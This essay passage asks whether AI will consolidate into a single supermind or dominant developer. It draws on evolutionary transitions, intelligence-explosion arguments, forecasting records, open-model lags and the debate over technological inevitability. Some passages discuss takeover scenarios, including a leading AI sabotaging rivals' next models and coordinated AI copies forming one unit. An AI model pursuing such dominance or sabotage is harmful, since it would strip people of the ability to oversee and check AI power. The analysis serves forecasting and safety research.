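Most living things are still single cells, and in many places being small and separate works better. Cavalier-Smith recalls that Lamarck, the early French evolutionist, wrongly explained the persistence of single-celled organisms by supposing that they had appeared too recently to have become multicellular yet. They existed for billions of years before complex multicellular life, and Cavalier-Smith thinks they may outlast it.

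Some lineages became multicellular and later returned to single cells. Yeasts evolved several times from fungi with many-celled filaments. In *The origin of multicellularity in cyanobacteria*, Schirrmeister, Antonelli and Bagheri (2011) reconstructed the ancestry of these photosynthetic bacteria on 10,000 possible family trees. They found that most living species, including most of the single-celled ones, probably had multicellular ancestors. The lineage returned to single cells at least five times, and at least one single-celled branch later became multicellular again.

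Several solitary species of sweat bee descend from bees that lived in small colonies with workers. This is a weaker counterexample, because their ancestors could probably still breed alone and so had not completed a transition as West and colleagues define it. Reversals are much rarer once the parts depend on one another, though some parasites have lost even their mitochondria. Mutual dependence therefore makes a merger last longer but does not make it irreversible.

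No organism has taken over the biosphere. Beren's explanation is that when one species becomes common, others gain by specializing in eating it, infecting it or avoiding it. This effect, called frequency-dependent selection, can keep many species going even under very strong competition. Beren thinks AI could escape it if greater intelligence won every kind of contest, leaving no specialty in which a weaker rival could survive, but calls this an exceedingly strong condition. For example, copying everything a president does doesn't make someone president.

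Stewart thinks free-living bacteria would benefit from cooperating but so far can do so only by staying in physical contact, which is useless in the tiny gaps between soil particles. He argues that humans are now bringing them into larger organizations by using them to make cheese and yogurt and by managing ecosystems. He also counts the bacteria in our intestines and in the roots of beans, but West and colleagues list both as partnerships that have not made a major transition. If being used to make yogurt counts as joining a larger organization, hardly any living thing could be evidence against the theory.

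The record also looks more directional than it is because humans trace it backward from their own lineage. If each of 10,000 lineages has a one in ten chance of merging in each of four periods, about 6,561 will never merge and about one will merge every time. If only that one produces historians, they will see an unbroken series of mergers in their past and may conclude that life tends toward merging. A bacterium's ancestry shows a few early mergers followed by billions of years without another.

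The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed out a related illusion. The first living things were about as simple as life can be, so random change could make their descendants more complex but hardly any simpler. The complexity of the most complex organism alive would therefore tend to rise over time, even if no lineage tended to become more complex.

### What repeated evolution can support

Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that replaying the history of life from an early point would almost certainly produce a different outcome, without humans. Another paleontologist, Simon Conway Morris, replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution repeatedly produces the same solutions, such as the similar eyes that octopuses and humans evolved independently. If Conway Morris is right, a forecaster can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it.

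The transitions provide some evidence for both views. *Genetics of a de novo origin of undifferentiated multicellularity* counts at least 25 separate origins of multicellular life and describes them as replicated natural experiments. But animals evolved only once, and as far as we know, the complex cell did too. A single origin isn't necessarily a fluke, since the first animals may have eaten or crowded out any later candidates, but it leaves biologists without other cases to compare.

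The 25 origins of multicellularity support a compromise between Popper, who denied that there could be a law of evolution, and Olding, who defended such laws. They can show what happens under particular conditions, but not that life must merge. For example, biologists have found that permanent multicellularity evolves only where daughter cells stay together. Popper accepted conditional generalizations of this kind. This one has been tested on many lineages, and a single counterexample would weaken it.

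The strongest claim of this kind about AI would be roughly that many copies of an AI will tend to act as one unit and displace looser groups if they share goals that don't drift, if whoever runs them can find and replace the copies that stray, and if they compete in work that rewards close coordination. Under this claim, the unit will be hard to break up if the copies also become too specialized to work alone.

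Even this claim leaves open how many such units there will be. Shulman describes one way that several could become one. Rival superorganisms could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, who would be regularly reset to a saved state so that they couldn't pass secrets to their own side, and such treaties could eventually cover the world. The rivals would have to want a treaty, and whether they would is a political question.

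Beren's other route depends on the internalization gap, the essay's term for the benefit of independent minds that one large mind could not reproduce within itself. If the gap is zero, a supermind loses nothing by absorbing everyone else. Researchers could begin to measure the gap now by comparing teams of copies of the best available model with teams that mix models from rival developers. If the mixed teams kept doing better on hard problems as the models improved, that would be evidence for a lasting gap, but if their advantage disappeared, one obstacle to a single supermind would be gone.

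## The forecast that one AI developer's lead will become permanent

One AI system could also end up without rivals, and without merging with any of them, if its developer got so far ahead that nobody could catch up. People who expect such a runaway lead usually reason like this:

1. AI does more and more of the work of AI research, so better AI makes research faster.
2. The leading developer gains the most, because it can use its newest models before selling them, and because its higher revenue buys more computing power.
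3. The gap between the leader and everyone else therefore widens.
4. Eventually rivals can't recover, either because they are too far behind or because the leader stops them.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. If AI doubled the speed of research at every company, for example, no company would pull away from the others.

### From Good to AI 2027

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for the first step in 1965, in a passage quoted in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. But he compared machines only with people. If ten companies built ultraintelligent machines in the same month,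 his argument would apply to all ten and give no reason to expect any one of them to win.

Bostrom tried to say when there would be a winner. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Once the AI supplies most of the effort itself, every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. (The infinity only means that the model has to break down before then.)

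Whether one developer wins depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start. Bostrom expected a head start of a few months to a few years. A takeoff lasting days would then probably leave one project in front, while one lasting decades would leave several. This conditional prediction doesn't cover whether the leader would use its advantage. The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but it did not use that time to stop the Soviet program.

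The AI company Anthropic made a bolder forecast to investors in a fundraising document that the news site TechCrunch obtained in 2023. The company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A company that believes this has a strong reason to raise billions of dollars quickly, and so do its competitors.

The most detailed version is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to help build the next. By September 2027 its algorithms are improving about fifty times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. A Chinese rival is only about two months behind, but two months at that speed equals more than eight years of ordinary progress. Even so, both of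 the scenario's endings involve a deal between the American and Chinese AI systems, rather than OpenBrain winning through its lead alone.

The authors chose 2027 because it was roughly their most likely year, though they thought later dates were quite possible, and they soon moved their estimates back. In November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030". The next month the group released a new model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than its old one had. Then progress sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from new evidence about Anthropic that AI research was accelerating several months ahead of the original scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

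By Popper's standards, the forecasters deserve credit for naming dates and revising them as evidence came in, which Marx and Engels never did. But a runaway lead depends on differences of months, and their estimates changed by years within months.

### Engineering or prophecy?

Popper distinguished predicting that a typhoon is coming from predicting that a shelter will survive one if its builders reinforce the north side. He called the second a technological prediction, the kind engineers rely on. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* applies his critique of historicism to the Singularity, a future point at which machines surpass human intelligence. Many writers have called the Singularity inevitable, and some have seen it as the natural result of a pattern in the growth of knowledge or in history.

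The paper places speculation about the Singularity's likelihood on the border between technological prediction and prophecy. People would build the machines, as they build shelters, but the Singularity is also supposed to lie beyond the permanent limits of human reason. After discussing the novels of Iain M. Banks and a story by Bruce Sterling, the paper concludes that imagining life among superior AIs requires even more skepticism than Popper's about our ability to understand our own history.

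The forecast of a runaway lead depends on both how fast a team can work and what it will discover. Engineers can measure how much faster a team works when AI writes its code, and estimate how much faster it would work if AI also ran the experiments. But they can't predict what the faster team will discover, or whether it could keep the discovery secret. If the leader found a much cheaper way to train models, secrecy would help it pull away, but a leak would let in dozens of new competitors.

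### Would the explosion last?

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that self-improvement would stay fast for long. He has five objections:

- **The claim is extraordinary.** Its supporters expect machines to become many times more intelligent than people within a short time, so they need unusually strong evidence.
- **Good ideas get harder to find.** American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.
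- **One bottleneck is enough.** If nine tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole job is only ten times faster.
- **Physics and money set limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
- **Computing power is not intelligence.** Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting.

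The bottleneck objection applies to AI companies. A commenter on Kwa's analysis of Anthropic calculated that if half of research time goes to tasks other than coding, and coding can't substitute for them, then even instant coding would only double the pace of research.

The objection that ideas get harder to find is weaker than it looks. In the discussion below Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, one reader cited work by the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who found that growth can still accelerate if the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose every doubling of AI capability doubles the amount of research done per month, but each doubling takes 50 percent more research than the last. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes nine and the third less than seven. Any number of doublings takes less than four years in total.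 But if each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so there is no explosion.

According to a reply in the same discussion, the paper never treated diminishing returns as decisive, and only asked for an argument strong enough to overcome them. That is fair, and such an argument would have to show how quickly research gets harder. Mowshowitz reports that the investigation at Anthropic had so far found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This counts against Thorstad, but only for now. The philosopher David Chalmers had defended the idea of an intelligence explosion by pointing out how much more Turing could design than an average person. Thorstad answered that this comparison covers only one early moment, when many easy ideas were left. The same objection applies to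 evidence from one good year at Anthropic.

### What a three-month lead is worth

A leader can become relatively much stronger even if its rivals never fall further behind in time. If capability doubles every D months and the follower is always L months behind, the leader's capability is 2^(L/D) times the follower's. With a constant three-month lead:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability compared with follower's |
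|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| Half a month | 64 times |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail by about 4.4 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

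In every row of the table, the follower reaches the leader's present level in three months, but the leader can do much more with those three months in the bottom rows. A leader with 1.7 times the follower's capability may just have a better product to sell, while one with 64 times might be able to break into its rivals' computers and sabotage their next models before they could defend themselves. Courts and parliaments wouldn't get any faster, so a lawsuit that could restrain the leader in a slow race might come too late in a fast one.

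The gap also changes if the doubling time changes. In the simplest model where capability reaches infinity at a fixed date, capability is proportional to 1 divided by the time remaining. A leader one year from that date is 1.25 times as capable as a rival three months behind it. The leader is 4 times as capable when it is one month away, and about 31 times as capable when it is three days away. If growth instead slowed to a constant amount each month, the ratio would shrink toward 1. Thorstad doesn't discuss competing companies, but if he is right that growth will slow, a three-month lead will matter less and less.

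None of these ratios gives the odds of winning a conflict because, unlike in chess, there is no record of past contests to check them against.

### How well have people forecast AI?

Popper's argument depends on the premise that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow. AI is a good place to test this premise because people have made many forecasts about it and haven't had to wait long for the results.

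The best forecasts have come from scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers use more computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced their measure of error by about 11 percent, and the pattern held over many such increases. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI accurately predicted its final error from smaller models, some of which had used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

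A scaling law gives the error that a model will have if someone trains it in a certain way, but doesn't imply that anyone will pay for the training. New knowledge can also change the best way to train a model. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The total error also doesn't show which abilities a model will have. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 mentions a reasoning task on which larger models had been doing worse, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

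The nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is closer to practical ability. It is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the rate has changed. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Over a year of 135-day doublings, the horizon would grow by a factor of 6.5, while a forecast based on the historical rate would predict a factor of 3.3.

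Even a forecaster who expected some acceleration could be too cautious. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model.

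The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend allowing for errors in the times people took on the tasks, and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a steady doubling of the horizon doesn't always mean a steady gain in ability.

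METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models were weaker where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. This matters for a runaway lead because research includes choosing what to investigate, and judgment could be the tenth of the job that remains slow.

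### Totals, discoveries and discoverers

The worst forecasts have been about mathematics. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI about a 9 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction, gave it about 2 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025, solving five of the six problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that this didn't mean AI would be good at research, since Olympiad problems already have known answers.

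Sixteen months later, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. Nobody extrapolating from that record could have predicted the total, let alone which problems would be resolved.

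Forecasters seem able to predict totals when the method and the kind of problem stay the same, as with scaling laws. Their predictions seem much less reliable when either changes, even if they know what a new kind of AI can do. OpenAI had announced a success rate of 45 percent before it gave a model about 4,000 open problems in October 2026. At that rate the model would have solved about 1,800, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that it solved or partly solved 372, or about 9 percent. The new problems may have been harder, but a forecaster would have needed to know how much harder to predict the total.

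Predicting who will make a discovery is harder still. After OpenAI published hundreds of results in October, a forecaster would have had good reason to pick it as the company whose AI would settle the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis on November 20 using Anthropic's internal models.

Popper's premise is too strong as he stated it, because researchers can predict some growth of knowledge quite accurately. But most of the successful forecasts are about the field's total progress, while a forecast of consolidation is about how that progress will be divided among developers. A forecast that the best AI's time horizon will double every four months could be just as accurate if one company made all the advances as if five companies took turns.

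### Who is ahead, and by how much

So far, AI developers have taken turns in the lead. On October 28, 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index of AI models, though only selected users had access to it. Three weeks later it ranked Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is evidence against a runaway lead at present, but weak evidence about the future, because we would also expect several companies to be close together shortly before one of them pulled far ahead.

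Revenue growth has not always favored the leader either. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for computing power, which keeps AI improving and brings in more revenue. OpenAI had an early advantage in this flywheel, but its revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year while Anthropic's has grown tenfold. At those rates, a company with a third of its rival's revenue would overtake it in about a year.

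Open models show how quickly followers can catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up how long before each open model's release a publicly available closed model had first reached its score:

| Open model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

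On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The lag has risen and fallen since 2024 with no clear trend. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. In October it put the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity, and hacking is one of the abilities a leader would need most in order to stop its rivals.

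The lag also depends on how it is measured, so a forecaster has to choose a measure before extrapolating it. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. It also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out. But by Raschka's figures, DeepSeek-R1 was nearly twice as far behind at release as Llama 3.1 had been.

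Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, tried it anyway. *Prediction* measured the gap in much the same way as Raschka and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026, the same day for which Raschka calculated the 93-day lag. It would be the same mistake to extrapolate from Mozilla's figures, which show open models' task length doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5. If both trends continued, open models would pass closed ones in about eleven months. But open models may be improving faster partly because they are following a path that closed models have already found, and they would lose that advantage once they caught up.

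Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", which is better evidence for a steady lag than for a widening or closing gap. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* also describes how closed developers could pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their users. Developers that are behind can study a published method, but they can't copy the millions of conversations a leading developer's models have had with users.

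All these comparisons involve models the public can use, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The best evidence about private models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, although other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

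This strongly supports the first step of the runaway argument. Mowshowitz notes that one forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The evidence that the leader gains most is much weaker. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was 1.4 times. If Anthropic really was improving at 1.9 times the old rate and everyone else at 1.4, in a year it would gain on them by half a year of progress at the old rate, or about three months at its new rate. But METR says the difference may instead arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

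Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But a company that AI has made twice as fast will keep accelerating only if the resulting improvements speed it up again by enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. METR could not settle this publicly in its report because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

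### Why several developers might stay in the race

Even if AI keeps speeding up research, several developers could remain powerful. A leader can use self-improvement to pull far ahead of its rivals only if its capability doubles several times before they reach the same stage. Training a new model has commonly taken three to six months, so a three-month lead is worth about one extra generation at most. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and AI can't yet speed that up much.

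The leader would then have to turn better AI into power over its rivals. Winning political influence or buying up the world's computing power would probably take longer than a few months. A cyberattack could be quick, but the victims would have AI nearly as good for their defense. Many small improvements might still add up over time, since a bigger company can invest more and grow faster. But rivals can see this coming. Even if the leader could beat any one of them, it might not be able to beat them all together, and they can join forces, as European states repeatedly did against Louis XIV and Napoleon.

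The best reply is that every part of this case depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every four months, a leader three months ahead is 1.7 times as capable as each follower, so two followers working together could outweigh it. If capability doubles every month, it would take eight followers to match the leader, and there may not be eight developers that close behind. Simply adding the followers' capabilities together is also generous to them. Developers can pool computing power, but eight AIs that can each complete an hour-long task may not be able to complete a day-long task together.

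Training time could shrink too. A developer can improve the software around a model without retraining it, and future models may learn new skills while they work. A large AI organization might also avoid the problem Beren described with the pharaoh and his general, since copies of one model are less likely to turn on each other. The leader could then grow well past the size at which human empires started to break up.

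Rivals also have to know that someone is pulling away. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) described it as plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research in mid-July. The public read this in November. That delay of nearly four months hardly matters if the leader's capability doubled once in that time, but if it doubled four times, the leader is sixteen times as capable as it was when its rivals should have started to organize.

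Secrecy can also hurt the leader. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that a rival power might attack first if it merely believed that one project was about to take over. A government that can't see inside a leading company has to guess how far ahead the company is, and may overestimate its lead. An attack prompted by the forecast of a permanent lead could end that lead and leave the world with several developers.

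The ratio of the leader's head start to the time capability takes to double is therefore the most useful thing to watch. According to recent figures, capability doubles roughly every four to five and a half months and the best open model is about three months behind, so the ratio is below one. If the doubling time fell to a month by the end of 2028 while the closest rival stayed three months behind, the case for several lasting powers would be much weaker. If the ratio were still around one, Anthropic's 2023 prediction that nobody could catch up would look wrong.

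## The claim that the future of AI is already written

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) claims that the future course of civilization is already fixed "to a first approximation", and that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone now chooses. This claim covers all of technology, while Anthropic's 2023 prediction covered two years of models. Few writers on AI have made an inevitability claim so openly.

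The three founded Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put up barriers, but these only delay the water on its way to the valley floor. The argument goes like this:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so technologies come in a fixed order.
2. Once the earlier ones exist, several people usually invent the next one independently.
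3. Societies that have never met arrive at the same basic technologies.
4. People can do without a technology that has good substitutes, but attempts to stop one fail when it offers a quick, overwhelming advantage.
5. AI that replaces workers entirely will offer such an advantage.
6. Full automation of the economy is therefore inevitable.

### What simultaneous invention can show

Barnett and colleagues point out that nobody could invent the telescope before learning to grind lenses, or electric lighting before learning to generate electricity. That is true, but these requirements allow more than one order of invention. Nobody needs a telescope to make a light bulb, so lenses, telescopes, generators and light bulbs could have come in six different orders. Two separate chains of five inventions each allow 252 orders.

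The order in which technologies are developed can matter a great deal. In *Technocalvinism*, the longest reply to the essay, Luke Drago of the AI company Workshop Labs writes that "you do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields," arguing that defenses against cyberattacks don't have to come after better attacks.

The evidence from repeated invention is better. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminum. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once needed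 a special explanation. (Merton called those "singletons", which has nothing to do with Bostrom's use of the word.)

These cases show that the world would have had aluminum smelting without Hall, but not that people find everything they could. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, about 264 apples get two or more hands, 368 get exactly one, and 368 get none. About 42 percent of the apples found are therefore multiple discoveries, even though more than a third of all the apples are missed. Historians can list multiple discoveries, but nobody can list the discoveries that have yet to be made.

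The same model gives the essay more support in the case of AI. If three thousand people reach for the thousand apples, they miss only about fifty. Many well-funded companies are looking for ways to automate work, so if a practical way exists, somebody will probably find it. But how many people look, and for how long, depends on investors and governments.

Simultaneous invention also weakens Popper's premise that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. When many capable people want the same result and have the same tools, a forecaster can expect one of them to succeed soon, without knowing how. This works only for discoveries that people are already looking for. The forecaster also has to know when the last requirement has been met, and that is usually clear only afterward. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues estimated from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4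 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. A forecaster in 2020 would have had to know already that computing power was the last requirement.

### Toys with wheels

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than ten thousand years. Both had irrigated farms, cities with street grids, money, a monarch, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They add that distant civilizations independently developed writing, metalworking and the wheel.

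The wheel was a bad example. Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, even though the Maya built paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas. The llama argument is weak, since llamas lived thousands of miles away in steep mountains. The wheelbarrow is a better point. Europeans had used carts for thousands of years but seem to have made little use of wheelbarrows before about 1200.

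Mexico has plenty of wheels now mostly because Europeans brought them, so someone who believes in a fixed course can't cite them as a case of separate societies converging. Drago also objects that if the thesis allows any delay, no missing invention can ever count against it.

The comparison leaves out that two societies on the same path can still be far enough apart for one to conquer the other. The Spanish had steel, guns, horses and oceangoing ships, and the Aztecs did not. With the help of smallpox and many thousands of local allies, the Spanish took the Aztec capital within about two years.

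### When do bans work?

The obvious counterexamples to the thesis are nuclear power, which the United States nearly stopped expanding, and human cloning, which no country allows. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to give up because people could burn coal, oil or gas instead. They consider nuclear weapons the true test, because these have no substitute and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They also mention Catholic monarchies that censored printing but couldn't contain Protestantism, British machine designs that smugglers took abroad in the early nineteenth century, and American restrictions on encryption that collapsed in the 1990s.

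They concede that cloning looks like a counterexample. But they think cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and people have been able to clone humans for only about one generation. This distinction is fair, since a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other.

Nuclear weapons are a more mixed test than the essay suggests, because nobody prevented their invention but governments did a lot to limit which countries have them. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now. Germany, Japan and others could build them but have chosen not to, partly because of a treaty and American promises of protection.

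Drago argues that renewable energy is a substitute people created on purpose. For a long time nothing could replace coal and oil at a similar price. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power anyway, until it became cheap enough to compete. (Drago says renewables produce close to half of all electricity, but the worldwide figure is nearer a third.) Barnett and colleagues treat the existence of a substitute as a given, but it partly depends on what people decide to fund.

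Drago wants the same to happen with AI. He proposes tools that make workers more productive, including assistants trained on one person's knowledge and loyal to that person, which his company is working on. Barnett and colleagues had tried to rule this out by arguing that any tool that needs a person is limited by the person. In their example, someone with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, while a factory could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. The comparison with energy favors Barnett and colleagues here, because a solar panel makes the same electricity as a coal plant, but a tool that has to wait for its user may never be as fast as a machine that doesn't. Drago's tools would probably need help from the law, or from customers who want to deal with a person.

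Drago calls the thesis unfalsifiable. If people did without a technology, defenders of the thesis can say that its advantage wasn't decisive. He also notices that the claim narrows as the essay goes on, from technologies in general to those with an overwhelming advantage. The narrower claim is more plausible, and it could be tested if the essay specified how large and how quick an advantage has to be. It doesn't, so defenders can decide after each case whether the advantage counts.

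Even so, they have a good point about bans. A ban on a useful technology has to hold every year and in every country, while the technology has to be developed only once. A ban with a 95 percent chance of lasting through each year has only about an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty years. Its supporters would have to strengthen it over time, for example by getting better at detecting violations.

### Do small events matter?

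Another objection is that small events can greatly change how technology develops. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack. If he had reported one, his superiors might also have doubted the warning, but if a nuclear war had followed, nobody would have trained GPT-4 in 2022.

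Printing is a less dramatic example. Chinese printers had movable type about four hundred years before Gutenberg, but it was much less useful to them because their script needed thousands of characters. European alphabets needed only a few dozen letters, and printing spread across the continent within decades. The same invention had very different effects because the writing systems differed, for reasons unrelated to printing.

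A determinist can reply that China has long had mass printing and that computers handle its characters easily. Each side is partly right, because some differences shrink with time, as when two countries both end up with printed books, while others grow, as when one country industrializes a century before another and colonizes it. To predict a feature of the future, a forecaster needs to know which kind of difference it depends on.

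*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that technology largely shapes societies but rejects the essay's conclusion. Plenty of water never reaches the sea, because it sits in lakes or stays frozen, some of it for more than a million years. Even when an outcome is inevitable, how it comes about matters. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada became independent gradually and peacefully, while India's independence came with a partition that displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

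Barnett and colleagues' strongest claim is that somebody will invent a very useful and much-wanted technology. Their critics have the better case on when it will arrive, what form it will take and who will control it, which is the subject of a forecast of consolidation.

### Short leads and single winners

The essay's forecast of automation would come true whether one company or five hundred did the automating. Its evidence even counts against a runaway lead, because nobody stays far ahead for long if rivals usually arrive at the same invention within months. This is consistent with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026, that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

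But a short lead can still produce a single winner. The essay's own three examples turned out very differently:

| Invention | Gap between inventors | What happened to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Hours | Bell's company had an American monopoly until its main patents expired in 1893 and 1894 |
| Aluminum smelting | Months | Hall's company was the only American producer until the Second World War |
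| Jet engine | About a month | Makers in several countries within ten years |

Bell's advantage over Gray came from patent law, since Gray was hardly behind. After the patents expired, thousands of new telephone companies started up, and by 1907 they ran about half the country's telephones. Bell's company then regained its dominance by buying many of them, and kept it until the government broke the company up in 1984. Simultaneous invention is therefore evidence against an unmatchable technical lead, but not against consolidation through patents, purchases or regulation.

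SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes talks in August 2026 between Google and Mechanize over the startup's technology and staff. By November, Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind.

Leads are also short only among people who learn from one another. Hall and Héroult didn't know about each other's work, but they relied on the same published chemistry and new electric generators. The Aztecs and the Spanish shared nothing, and the gap between them was enormous. AI developers are much more like Hall and Héroult, though they could become more isolated if they get better at keeping secrets. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, said in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their models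 and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence. This may well be wise, but the added security would also help a leader stay ahead.

### "If we don't build it, others will"

Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the automation of work or wait for others to start it. They end by inviting software engineers to apply for a job and help "accelerate the inevitable".

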